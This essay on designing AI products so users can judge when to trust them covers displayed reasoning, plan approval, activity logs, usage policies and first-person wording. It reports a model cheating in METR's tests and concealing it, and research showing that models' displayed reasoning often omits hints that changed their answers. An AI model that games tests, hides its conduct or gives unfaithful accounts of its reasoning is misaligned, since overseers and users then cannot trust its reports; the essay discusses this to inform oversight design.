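Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, and some products show that reasoning or a summary of it. The displayed reasoning resembles the intermediate results that Lee and See recommended showing, but it may leave out something that determined the answer. A pump controller, by contrast, calculates its correction from the flow reading shown on its panel.

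In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's displayed reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They inserted hints into questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but users can't assume that the displayed reasoning is complete. They can still check it for wrong figures and unjustified steps, but it is safer not to treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

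Marking the parts that need attention may help users more than showing everything. In a study with 30 programmers, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted parts of a model's code suggestions. Highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability brought no benefit, but highlighting the parts that programmers were predicted to be most likely to change led to faster work and more targeted edits.

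An agent can also show its plan before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues gave 248 people simulated agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agents worked well if the plan was good and the user helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily misplaced their trust when a plan only looked plausible. Asking users to approve a plan therefore does little to protect them if they cannot tell whether it will work. A plan can show the accountant that the agent will delete duplicate invoices, but not that it will mistake two monthly payments of the same amount for duplicates.

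An activity log can show her that mistake afterwards if software outside the agent keeps the log. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests and concealed some of its cheating, so its own summary of the work would have been unreliable. OpenAI detected the behaviour through internal monitoring. METR was reassured that the cheating was so visible, but warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection.

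A complete log may run to thousands of lines, which few users will read. The experiment with nuclear plant operators also suggests that separate displays of an agent's steps carry a risk, because operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant itself. It is unknown whether this applies to office work, but a designer could avoid the problem by marking the agent's changes in the accountant's own spreadsheet, with the old value beside the new one. The software could also stop before steps that she cannot undo, such as sending a payment, and show the exact amount and recipient.

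### The purpose of a general system

A notice on a pump controller can state the range of flows it was built for, but developers cannot write such a notice for a chatbot, which one person may use for tax questions, poems and computer code. Instead, they publish usage policies, which list forbidden uses, and system cards, which report test results. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution also describe how the companies want their models to behave, for example how honest they should be and whose instructions should take priority.

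These descriptions bring purpose closer to what it means in trust between people, because a company that wants its model to be honest and to care about users is describing something like character. But the accountant cannot learn from them whether the model can read scanned invoices. The usage policy does not help her either, because it allows the model to read invoices however badly it does so.

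When people aren't told what range of tasks a system can handle, they work it out for themselves. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how they do this. People form beliefs about language models much as they do about other people. For example, someone whose friend is fussy about grammar may expect the friend to be good at constructing sentences. This works poorly for systems with uneven abilities. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that writes an excellent letter about an invoice may still misread the invoice.

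Someone who builds a narrower product from the general model can again state the range of inputs on which the product has been tested. The accountant's firm could offer its staff an invoice assistant with the notice "Tested on printed invoices in English. Not tested on handwriting." The software could repeat the second sentence whenever someone uploads a handwritten page. Google PAIR similarly recommends that when a user enters an airport as the destination, a navigation app mention that its traffic data refresh only once an hour. The firm that adapts the model would have to do the testing, since the model's developer cannot foresee every use.

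### Teaching users where the systems fail

Training can teach people to use chatbots more effectively without teaching them when to be careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found signs of this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study of consultants who used GPT-4. They designed one business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and about 60 percent of those who had also received an overview of how to prompt it. The overview may have raised consultants' trust in GPT-4 without helping them tell when it was reliable. However, this result comes from a single problem, and the overview was not a course on GPT-4's errors.

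*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, describes an exercise closer to Lee and See's advice. Groups of students explore how people and AI systems express confidence and share surprising results with the class. This is a suggestion for teachers, not evidence that the exercise changes how students rely on chatbots. A good test would measure their reliance some weeks later and with a newer model, because a lesson about particular errors also goes out of date.

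Warnings on some answers may also make people more careful with unmarked ones, which designers may not intend. When Kim's search engine gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people were right 43.6 percent of the time if other answers had contained first-person doubts, and 33.0 percent if none had. The researchers did not test this difference directly. Such general caution helps when a system is often wrong, but wastes time when it is reliable.

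Practice with agents could start with tasks whose results are easy to check. Google PAIR advises designers to hand over control in small steps, and to automate more "when trust is high, or risk of error is low". But trust can be high even when the risk of error is not low, because the user who trusts an agent most may have checked it least. The number of verified results on the user's own tasks would be a better reason than trust to give an agent more freedom.

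### Voice, first-person wording and trust

Lee and See's warning about conversational partners now applies to products that talk, say "I" and answer almost any question. Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested two of these features in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), with 2,165 Americans and a simulated language model. Participants rated the system as more human and its information as more accurate when speech accompanied the text. Saying "I" instead of "the system" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only in one of the contexts tested. These ratings don't show how often people would have acted on wrong information.

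In Kim's experiment, first-person expressions of doubt did not make the search engine seem more human. Its average rating for seeming human, on a five-point scale, was 3.00 with them and 3.07 without any expressions of doubt. They did make people less inclined to use the search engine, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid them even if they prevent mistakes. Impersonal expressions of doubt did not have this drawback, but their effect on accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

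Kim and colleagues warn that first-person wording could make unjustified confidence more persuasive too, citing research in which personal messages involved people more than general ones. A designer could use "I" only for doubts and attribute confident statements to their sources. The accountant would read "I'm not sure this receipt is deductible" when the system is in doubt, and "The tax office's guide lists this expense as deductible", with the passage beside it, when it is confident.
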